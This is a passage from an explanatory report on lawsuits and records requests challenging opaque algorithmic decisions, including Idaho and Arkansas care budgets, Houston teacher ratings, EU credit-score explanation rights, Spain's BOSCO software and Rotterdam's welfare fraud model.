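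She refused to let the state withhold the manual throughout an appeal. She wrote that if the two sides could not agree on conditions for sharing it, they could instead give recipients an independent, trained assessor who had access to the manual and could testify for them. This would have let an expert inspect the manual without making it public.

The publisher had already given notice in April 2023 that it would not renew its contract, and in July it told the state that it would not let recipients have the manual under any circumstances. The court confirmed Dale's ruling in March 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), and Idaho had to start looking for a tool again.

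A year later, Winmill held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, but he did not blame its choice of tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) notes that the recipients' own lawyers had belonged to the group that reviewed the candidate tools. Nobody had foreseen a dispute over the manual. He faulted the department for postponing the new system on its own authority when a condition of federal pandemic funding made the change more burdensome. He ordered it to pay for a year of monitoring by the recipients' lawyers.

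By then the court had appointed a special master, Ruby Moore, to help choose and introduce a new tool. By September 2025 the department had narrowed the choice to three assessments and expected to announce one by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025). In November 2025, the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reported that there was still no fair new system in place, almost nine years after Winmill approved the settlement.

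### Arkansas and the care tiers

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In January 2016, the state began using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups instead. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved its new care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

The formula uses some of a person's assessment answers to place them in a tier, and each tier provides a set number of hours of care. In an invented example, the top tier provides 40 hours a week to people who have a listed illness and need help with at least three daily tasks. The next tier provides 28. If an assessor decides that someone who needed help with three tasks can now do one alone, that person drops from 40 hours to 28. If a programmer leaves an illness off the list, everyone who has it loses the same 12 hours,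 but no individual's letter looks wrong.

The litigation revealed coding errors in the Arkansas software that affected people with cerebral palsy and diabetes, but the court rulings were based on how the state had adopted the formula. Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the formula had cut home-care hours by 43 percent on average. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour that November (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017).

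On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before using the formula for about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. He banned the formula until the department had adopted it properly. The notice requirement lets people object to a formula before an agency adopts it, but it does not entitle them to see why their own hours fell.

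The ban was therefore easy to get around. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a committee of legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt over the rule, but the state Supreme Court overturned his order. In a dissent that the newspaper quoted, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the ban by going to the legislature.

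In 2019, Arkansas switched to a different assessment and to written standards that allot time for each task, such as bathing. A recipient can more easily dispute the minutes allowed for a bath than the boundaries of a tier.

### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), software owned by the company SAS, and used the ratings to decide which teachers to keep. EVAAS compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, and uses the result to assign one of five ratings. Teachers with a result below −2 received the lowest rating.

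A small difference could therefore change a teacher's rating. With a standard error of 1.2, a teacher whose students fell 2.40 points short of average growth would score −2.00 and get the second-lowest rating, while a shortfall of 2.41 points would give a score of −2.01 and the lowest rating.

The district wanted to remove at least 85 percent of the teachers it considered ineffective based on their EVAAS scores. About a quarter of these teachers left in 2013–14. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014 to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts. They did not seek damages.

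In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith explained why the teachers could not check their scores. SAS kept the code and much of the method secret even from the school district, which did not check the results. The teachers also lacked other teachers' data, on which every score depended. Suppose, in a much simplified version, that students in three classes improve by 8, 10 and 12 points. The average is 10, so the first teacher scores −2. If the 12 was a mistake and the third class really improved by only 6 points, the average would be 8 and the first teacher should have scored 0, but that teacher could not discover the mistake from their own records.

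The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their scores. The teachers' expert could not either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate one person's score after finding a mistake, because doing so would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might change other teachers' results.

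Smith relied on an earlier case in which the government dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and Smith thought teachers were equally entitled to check their scores.

The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. A similar argument had helped defeat Eric Loomis, whose judge said the risk score had not changed his sentence. Smith rejected the district's argument because its own policy made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and set targets for removing low-scoring teachers. He found it hard to believe that a hearing officer would ignore that policy.

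### Why the court left SAS's code secret

The district argued that due process did not allow teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but he did not accept that they excused the district from providing due process. If a public agency makes such important decisions with a secret algorithm that prevents a fair hearing, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy while "leaving the trade secrets intact".

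Smith denied the district's request for judgment without a trial on the due-process claim, so that claim could go ahead. The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too inaccurate to be a rational way to judge them. Smith wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. So whether a score is lawful can depend more on whether teachers can check it than on how accurate it is.

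The two sides settled in October 2017, before a trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not verify. According to the American Federation of Teachers, this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016.

### What each remedy achieved

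Restoring benefits helped people soonest. Idaho's injunction restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. It took effect years before the court found the formula unreliable, and recipients did not have to prove that their own budgets were wrong. But restoration works only for people who had an earlier budget, so it does not help new applicants.

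Correcting a fault requires someone to find it and an agency to act on it. In response to Winmill's order to improve the formula, the department promised to replace it but kept using it while looking for something better. In Arkansas, correcting the code for cerebral palsy could have helped people with that condition but would not have changed the abrupt drop between tiers.

When a tool's owner won't disclose how it works, the most direct remedy is to stop using it. In Houston, SAS kept its code but lost a use for its product, and teachers no longer faced dismissal over scores they couldn't check. That result lasted because the settlement allowed future use only if teachers could verify their scores. Griffen's ban in Arkansas, by contrast, let the state bring back the same formula once it had properly adopted a rule.

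Ending a tool's use is also easier when the government has another way to make the decisions. Houston could still judge teachers by watching them teach, but Idaho has to set thousands of care budgets every year, and when it lost the Supports Intensity Scale it had only the old formula to fall back on. Ending a tool's use also doesn't reveal past errors. The Houston case never established whether SAS had calculated any teacher's score incorrectly, although the district had approved severance packages for dozens of teachers it had proposed to remove over performance and students' lack of progress.

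## European credit scores and the right to an explanation

Houston's teachers could not check the scores that threatened their jobs. In the Austrian phone-contract case, the applicant, called CK in the court papers, had good reason to think the information about her score was wrong. It showed very good credit, but the operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of a credit bureau's automated assessment.

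### CK's refused phone contract

The bureau, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". That did not explain why the operator had turned her down. Austria's data protection authority ordered the bureau to say more, and the bureau went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret. It lost in October 2019, and the decision became final.

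The bureau still sent nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to act on it, but the city replied that the bureau had already done enough. She then sued to have the decision enforced.

The Vienna Administrative Court had to decide exactly what the bureau must hand over, and it appointed an expert to advise it. The expert said the bureau should disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK verify this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the European Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the bureau to disclose.

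### When the right applies

CK relied on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person may still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

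Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It also lets them find out whether a company makes such decisions and what consequences to expect.

Credit scoring did not fit these articles neatly, because one company calculates the score and another turns the applicant away. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, argued that it only supplied a score and that the company receiving it made any decision, as PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* explains. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract.

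Without that ruling, CK could have been left with no explanation from either company. The operator had made the decision without knowing the formula, and the bureau, which did know it, could have argued that it had not decided anything.

### What the bureau has to explain

The European Court of Justice answered the Vienna court on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. It held that a person in CK's position has a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" matters because a general description of how credit scoring works would not tell CK what had happened to her.

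The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. In paragraph 59 the judges held that a company cannot comply by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail. Most people could not use either to contest a decision, which is the main purpose of the right. The judges added that a company must explain its system even when the system is complicated.

In paragraph 62, the judges suggested a more useful method, though they did not make it compulsory. The Vienna court could accept an explanation that told CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. That court had asked about a list of seven kinds of information, including the origin of each input and its influence on the score, but the judges did not adopt the list. Bureaus therefore know what an explanation must achieve but have some freedom in how to write it.

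The judges held that if the bureau had sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, she was entitled to see the operator's version under the general right of access to personal data. The bureau would also have to explain why the two differed.

### Explaining an invented score

Suppose a bureau scores people on how long they have lived at their address, how old their oldest bank account is, and how many companies have made credit enquiries about them this year.

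`score = 500 + 20*(years at address, up to 5)`
`            + 10*(age of oldest account, up to 10)`
`            - 40*(credit enquiries this year)`

A phone operator requires 600 points. One applicant has lived at her address for a year, has a six-year-old account and has had one enquiry. She scores 500 + 20 + 60 − 40 = 540, and the operator refuses her.

A patient reader could work through this formula, but a real one may have hundreds of terms. The bureau could instead tell her what would have happened if her data had been different:

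| Change in her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | Refused |
| Four years at her address instead of one | 600 | Accepted |
| An account ten years old instead of six | 580 | Refused |
| No credit enquiry instead of one | 580 | Refused |
| No enquiry and an account eight years old | 600 | Accepted |

The applicant can see that her recent move lowered her score the most. If she has lived at the same address for six years, she has found an error that took 80 points off her score and lost her the contract. She can also object that moving house is weak evidence of whether she pays her phone bill.

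But she cannot tell whether the explanation is complete. Suppose the real program starts from 560 points and subtracts 60 for her postcode, a deduction the bureau does not mention. The figures in the table would stay the same, because every row assumes her current address. Someone in another district with otherwise identical data would score 600 and get the contract. The Vienna expert's list of other scores could help expose this omission.

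A bureau with a simple formula can reasonably worry that a competitor who collected enough of these explanations could reconstruct it. The table, for example, shows that three extra years at an address are worth 60 points. With a trained model, thousands of inputs may interact, so a handful of such changes reveals little about the rest.

### Who sees the trade secrets

The European Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation, but it did not give CK the formula or other people's scores. If a bureau believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

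This resembles in camera review in an American court, except that the company claiming secrecy must submit the material, and the person, unlike Corey Pickett, does not have to show why they need something they have never seen.

The ruling also ended a general exclusion in Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, which had, as a rule, denied people access to their data where this would endanger a business secret. The judges held that a member state may not decide in advance whether access or secrecy prevails. Blasek (2025) notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice, ruling in 2014 under an older law, treated SCHUFA's formula, its weights and the make-up of its comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the interest in transparency.

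Austria's data protection authority reacted within two weeks. In a circular to the credit industry's trade association, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) warned that a general description would probably no longer be enough, that credit bureaus must hand over any secrets they relied on, and that it could fine bureaus that did not cooperate.

The arrangement depends on public bodies being willing to look closely, and their record is mixed. The City of Vienna accepted the bureau's answer to CK even though a court had already found it inadequate. A judge with the formula could also check whether an explanation is true, but the European court mentioned only weighing interests. No published decision appears to show what CK finally received.

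### Austrian courts after the ruling

The first results favoured people who asked for explanations. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that on 28 May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided a 2018 complaint about another credit bureau's three-page answer. The bureau had denied making automated decisions and said it held no specific score for the complainant. The proceedings showed that it had sent companies a rating of 2.02, meaning "very good creditworthiness", in 2016 and 2018.

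The bureau also claimed trade secrets, but it did not specify which information was secret or submit it to the judges, despite their repeated requests. The judges rejected the claim and gave the bureau four weeks to explain its scoring. The case exposed a false statement about what data the bureau held, and no explanation written by the bureau alone would have corrected it.

A year later, Austria's highest administrative court made the right harder to use. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled in the case of a man who had asked a credit bureau for an explanation in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019. Such companies check scores when deciding whether to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments, and a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal.

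The lower court had treated that possibility as enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the judgment aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made a decision about this man or how it affected him. The right covers a score only if the company was largely guided by it in making a particular decision.

This follows the GDPR's wording closely, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions described in Article 22. It also means that people cannot use the provision before applying for a loan to find out how a bureau would judge them. Even after a refusal, the customer may not know how much the score counted, because only the company that refused them can say. The complainant in the 2025 case, whose rating was very good, might have struggled to show that the rating had led to a harmful decision.

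On the same day, the court decided a second case, this one about the statistics used in a credit score. PPC Land reports that the court did not regard general economic figures as personal data merely because a bureau uses them to calculate someone's score. A person therefore cannot demand them under the general right of access. The court left open whether a bureau must disclose them as part of an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

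### A score of 85.96 percent in Wiesbaden

Germany's most detailed ruling came in the lawsuit that had led to the 2023 SCHUFA judgment. In July 2018 a woman applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent, labelled "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused her. The score was SCHUFA's estimate of how likely she was to repay, meaning a risk of default of about one in seven.

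Nothing in her file obviously explained her lower score. According to PPC Land, she had no record of missed payments and had met her mortgage commitments. TeamBank used a scorecard that SCHUFA had built for this one loan product. The product's borrowers defaulted more often than ordinary bank customers, which explained why applicants in general scored lower on the scorecard, but not why she did.

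SCHUFA sent her lists of the kinds of data it used but refused to reveal the calculation. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse found this sufficient in June 2020. She sued the commissioner the following month.

PPC Land dates the Wiesbaden Administrative Court's judgment to 19 November 2025, while IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), from a regional chamber of commerce, gives 19 December, the date of the court's press release. The judges held that SCHUFA owed her an account of her own score. PPC Land lists what it must contain:

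- which of her data SCHUFA used, including any about her neighbourhood, and why those data help to predict repayment;
- the factors in order of their influence on the score;
- how changes in her data would have altered the result;
- why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk.

SCHUFA may keep its formula, exact weights and comparison groups secret. Even so, the required explanation reveals much more than Eric Loomis's COMPAS report did in Wisconsin. From a ranking of the factors, he could have learned whether his arrests mattered more than his failures under supervision, even without seeing the points for each.

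The court ordered the commissioner to make SCHUFA do this, rather than ordering SCHUFA directly. It let him choose the means and allowed an appeal. The woman had won a better explanation, though not the loan, more than seven years after the bank refused her.

### How much the score must matter

TeamBank had told the commissioner that it requested the special score for every application but treated it as one factor among several. The Wiesbaden judges thought the bank relied on it enough, since it would hardly have commissioned its own scorecard otherwise. Other German trial courts have also been quick to find that scores were decisive. In March 2025, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred this from a score's commercial use and from letters written by banks, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

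On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the appeal judgments in four cases brought by people who wanted more information from SCHUFA, and sent all four back to Dresden for a new hearing, as n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. People can demand details of the calculation if the score was decisive in a company's decision about a contract.

The press disagreed about who had won. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, called it a decision in favour of the data collectors, while *Schufa-Score vor Gericht* reported that the court had strengthened consumers' position. Both readings are understandable, because the judges confirmed that SCHUFA can owe a detailed explanation, but a claimant may first have to show how a bank or retailer used the score. If courts require direct evidence of this, many people with a real grievance will fail to get an explanation. The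 court in Bamberg inferred the score's role from how companies ordinarily use scores, a standard that is easier for an individual to meet.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

By then SCHUFA had introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves. It launched on 17 March 2026 and replaced about 250 data points with twelve published criteria, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the earlier number at about 100 rather than 250.

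A person receives points for each criterion, and the total lies between 100 and 999. The criteria include past payment defaults, the age of the person's oldest credit card, and how long they have lived at their address. SCHUFA says consumers and companies now see the same score for the first time.

SCHUFA now publishes the points behind this score instead of only explaining it, so anyone can add them up and compare the total with the one SCHUFA reports. As with Idaho's care budgets, though, people can confirm that the total is correct without learning whether each fact should count for as many points as it does.

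When SCHUFA described its progress in 2026, about a quarter of the companies that had bought its older industry scores had switched to its new published score, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to switch by the end of the year. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to change, and the transition runs until the end of 2028. Until then, a consumer may calculate their new score correctly and still be refused based on an older one.

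On 30 September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA offered other scoring models besides the published one, including one for mortgages. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) called these "invisible" scores. SCHUFA denied that it lacked transparency. The criticism still matters to home buyers, because the twelve criteria may not tell them how SCHUFA rates them for a mortgage.

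### What consumers complained about

vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, examined cases that people had brought to its advice centres between March and May 2026. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), one man reports a score of 695 although he had more than €300,000 available and no debts. Others had fallen from a top rating to a middling one when the system changed, although their finances had stayed the same. Some wrote to SCHUFA and got a general reply or none at all.

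The federation chose unusually striking cases and warns that they do not show how common such problems are. It presents many of them as failures of transparency, but several suggest that publishing the criteria had worked, since people could challenge specific criteria they would have had trouble identifying under the old score. One person objected to losing points for changing providers to save money. Another asked what their home had to do with their finances, and a third argued that rewarding an old credit card penalises the young and people who never needed one.

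Publication also helped one consumer identify and challenge SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA did not tell him where its date had come from, and offered to correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence.

These are mostly disputes about what a credit score should take into account, which a right to an explanation cannot settle. German lawmakers have partly addressed this in section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which sets rules for scoring and for the data that bureaus may use. Individuals still enforce their rights through the GDPR. The federation vzbv expected section 37a to apply from November 2026 but was unsure whether it would cover every score that companies buy from outside providers.

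### Did the lawsuits bring about the new score?

Given the timing, the rulings probably had some influence on SCHUFA's transparent score. SCHUFA announced it in April 2025, sixteen months after losing the 2023 case and less than two months after the CK ruling. A score calculated by adding twelve numbers is also much easier to explain to each person who asks, and providing that explanation had just become a legal duty.

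SCHUFA gives other reasons and mentions no court ruling. It says that its previous scores dated from 2016, that people had since begun taking out more very small loans and using comparison websites, and that they wanted more control over their data. BIIA, a business information association, reports that SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began making the company's procedures more transparent shortly after taking office about five years earlier. If so, the effort began before either European judgment, but after the Wiesbaden lawsuit and years of criticism from consumer groups.

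SCHUFA published more than the courts required, which is further evidence that they were not the only cause of the change. No European ruling required it to publish a formula or its point values, and the judges in Wiesbaden later confirmed that it could keep them secret. It could have complied with the law by writing better letters. Litigation probably added to existing pressure, but no public evidence shows that SCHUFA would have kept the old score without it.

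The announcement affected the litigation because the Wiesbaden judges saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to withhold an explanation of its old score when it had promised complete openness about the new one. A company that publishes voluntarily can therefore weaken its later claims to secrecy.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had used the same two GDPR articles before CK's case was decided. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated and Uber had to explain them. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola to explain systems that included a fraud score and a profile of each driver's earnings. The judges ruled that trade secrecy did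 not justify withholding all of this information.

Unlike CK, the drivers faced a single company that ran the software and acted on its results, so they did not have to prove how much an outside customer had relied on a score. The dispute was about whether a human had really taken part in the decisions.

Uber did not fully comply at first. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court held that it had still not properly explained two drivers' dismissals and that it owed €584,000 in daily penalties under the earlier order. Ola's compliance is less well documented. The daily penalties made delay expensive for Uber, whereas CK won a final decision in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later.

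### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. It would also let companies automate decisions for a contract even if a human could have made them. These changes would not in themselves remove the right to an explanation, which already covers lawful automated decisions.

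The package would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. PPC Land reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected that this would reduce the law's reach considerably, and that the Dutch government raised serious concerns about the package. A credit score would remain personal data because the bureau knows whom it is scoring, but the bureau might find it easier to withhold general statistics like those in the Austrian case. The package was still a proposal in June 2026.

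Even without these changes, C-203/22 is narrower than a public-records ruling such as the one that opened a welfare program's source code in Spain. Only people who can point to a decision about themselves can rely on it, so a journalist or researcher cannot use it to learn how a bureau treats everyone else.

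## Welfare software opened by public-records law in Spain and Rotterdam

Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, requested the code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills, under Spain's transparency law. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, used records requests to obtain the model Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. BOSCO applies written rules, but Rotterdam's model had learned from past investigations, so Lighthouse needed more than source code to understand it.

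### How Civio found errors in BOSCO

The discount, called the *bono social*, is for households the law treats as vulnerable. An electricity company enters an applicant's details into BOSCO, which belongs to Spain's energy ministry. BOSCO checks them against official records and returns a green or red flag. The company must follow the result, and a refused applicant receives no reasons, according to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended Civio's case.

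Everyone who already had the discount had to reapply by the end of 2018. About 1.5 million people succeeded, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code*. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) puts the number at 1.1 million, out of 5.5 million who could have qualified. It attributes the low uptake to the complicated application process and poor information as well as the software, so neither figure measures BOSCO's errors.

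Civio had worked with Spain's competition regulator on a simpler online tool to help people apply. It therefore had its own working version of the rules to compare with a refusal when rejected applicants began to call. One of them was a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. FSFE reports that she qualified as a pensioner and widow even if she earned too much under the income test, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Two invented lines show this kind of fault:

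`BOSCO:  if income > limit: refuse`
`Law:    if income > limit and not qualifying_pensioner: refuse`

A wrong refusal could also come from a mistyped form or an outdated tax record. To find out whether the program was at fault, Civio asked the ministry in September 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which Spanish law treats as a refusal.

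Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which reviews such refusals. In February 2019, the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected as intellectual property. The ministry released a description of what BOSCO does and test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant. Civio found from these documents that BOSCO was turning down people who qualified. Civio later told the Supreme Court that the program wrongly refused widows and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require.

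### Six years in court

Civio went to court for the code because it suspected further errors. The first judge ruled against it in December 2021, reasoning that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked and that anyone refused the discount could appeal. The documents had exposed faults in the design, but they could not reveal any mistakes programmers had made when turning it into code.

The judge also accepted the government's security argument. A ministry technology official had warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach linked databases, including records of disability and gender-based violence. He wrote that intruders might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that revealing any program's source code makes its weaknesses more serious. The Audiencia Nacional, a higher court,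 upheld the refusal in April 2024.

By then, the council that had first refused access to the code had changed its position on public algorithms. It issued decisions favouring more openness in January and September 2024, and withdrew from the case when Civio appealed to the Supreme Court.

### The Supreme Court's judgment

On 11 September 2025, the Tribunal Supremo ordered the government to give Civio the code. The judges described access to public information as a constitutional right, although not one of the "fundamental" rights that Spain's constitution protects most strongly. Anyone can exercise it without giving a reason. Authorities may refuse a request under the transparency law's exceptions only if the refusal is justified and proportionate in that case.

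Copyright covered the code, as Civio conceded at the hearing. Civio had earlier argued that BOSCO was in effect a regulation, and so exempt from copyright, but the judges treated it as a tool for applying regulations. They still gave the copyright little weight. Copyright mainly lets creators recover their investment, but the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and had no market to lose. A ban on sharing the code or a signed promise of confidentiality could reduce any remaining risk.

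The judges accepted the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried some security risk, but objected that those courts had never weighed the risk against the public interest. If a risk common to all source code justified refusal, no one could ever obtain source code. BOSCO's code also contained no applicants' data, and outside scrutiny might help the ministry find and fix weaknesses. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

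The judges stressed, in favour of disclosure, that BOSCO gives no reasons for its decisions and that a single error in it would affect many applicants. No independent authority checked such programs. Civio therefore needed the code itself, since a description of how BOSCO worked would not let it check exactly whether the program followed the law.

Civio wanted to check the rules that applied to everyone, and a programmer could read the code on its behalf. So unlike CK in the Austrian credit case, Civio did not need an explanation that a layperson could follow.

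### How far the Spanish ruling reaches

Civio says the judgment now applies to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The judges were more cautious, saying that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. The facts of the case also strongly favoured Civio, because the state owned BOSCO, which granted or refused a social benefit without a human decision.

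A program owned by a contractor would be a harder case, since the company could lose sales. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) shows how public-records requests for such programs can fail in the United States. The Electronic Privacy Information Center requested records on Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product. Some agencies released contracts that required validation tests but withheld the test results as proprietary or confidential.

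The ruling also binds only Spanish authorities. In the Netherlands, a volunteer for FSFE lost a case over the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates and has no effect on anyone's benefits.

Civio had won access but still did not have the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Its English-language news page had no announcement of delivery as of August 2026, but this is weak evidence because Civio had added nothing to the page since November 2025. Delay would not be unusual, since Civio counted 324 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which the central government had failed to comply with transparency decisions.

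No findings from BOSCO's code are known to have been published, so the known errors come from complaints and the documents released in 2019. The judgment's effect on other requests is also unclear. Madrid's city government describes the judgment as especially relevant to requests for source code (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025), but no later release of code can be clearly attributed to it. The transparency council had already changed its position in 2024, so it might have approved some later requests even without the judgment.

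### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits from investigators who reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even a small mistake could lead to a cut in benefits or a large repayment demand.

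The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationship history, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) explains that the model combined 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts a person using up to nine yes-or-no questions and outputs a number, and the model combines the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Training builds the trees one after another, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

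Here is an invented model with only two trees:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person under 30? | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Has the person passed the Dutch language requirement? | −0.3 | +0.2 |

A 25-year-old who has not passed gets 0.6, and a 50-year-old who has passed gets −0.5. In the real model, the effect of one answer could depend on many others, so nobody could work out a person's score from the list of variables.

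### How the journalists got the model

Lighthouse Reports sent records requests to governments across Europe and spent almost two years collecting material. Authorities usually refuse such requests, citing privacy and intellectual property, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Rotterdam's first reply was unusually generous and included the source code used to train the model, the variables ranked by importance, performance reports and the city's handbook for data scientists.

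The journalists negotiated for about another year before Rotterdam agreed in autumn 2022 to release the trained model itself. None of the dozens of other cities they contacted disclosed as much.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising each variable instead. The charts came as a web page, and the journalists found the individual records behind them in the page's code. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said the disclosure "should not have happened", reported it to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists moved the records to a secure location and decided to keep them until they had published their findings.

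### What the tests showed

With both the model and the records, the journalists could run two kinds of test. They compared how often real groups in the data, such as parents and people without children, scored in the highest tenth. Equal treatment in this sense means:

`P(flagged | parent) = P(flagged | not a parent)`

They also made copies of the whole dataset and changed one characteristic for everyone. Every person was a woman in one copy and a man in another, with all other details unchanged, so any difference in the scores came from gender alone.

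The two tests could give considerably different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate, but giving everyone one child raised the rate to only 1.09 times. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from other characteristics they tended to share. Changing only gender widened the gap in average scores from 0.01 to almost 0.02, because women's other characteristics had partly hidden its effect.

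| Comparison | Method | Difference in how often people were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People with and without financial problems | Real groups | More than 2 times |
| Poor and strong Dutch | All language-skill variables changed | 2.2 times |
| Women and men | Only gender changed | 1.25 times |
| Migrant mother and single Dutch man | Whole profile changed | More than 5 times |

Age had the largest effect and by itself could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The training data offered little basis for judging young people, since it included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size as the training data would have included about 880.

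These differences do not prove that the model was wrong about the groups it flagged more often. Rotterdam withheld the labels showing whom investigators had found to have broken the rules, so Braun and colleagues could not check whether, for example, women with high scores broke the rules as often as men with the same scores. The dispute over COMPAS centred on this comparison, which reporters could make because they had defendants' later criminal records. Rule-breakers also made up a far larger share of Rotterdam's training data than of its welfare population, and some of the invented people had unlikely combinations of characteristics.

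The evidence on overall performance is stronger because it came from the city. Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection. About 21 percent of randomly selected recipients had broken a rule, so the figure for people the model selected would be about 32 percent. One outside expert called the model "essentially random guessing", which is too harsh if those figures are right, though about two-thirds of the people it selected for investigation would still have broken no rule.

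### What the code alone would not have shown

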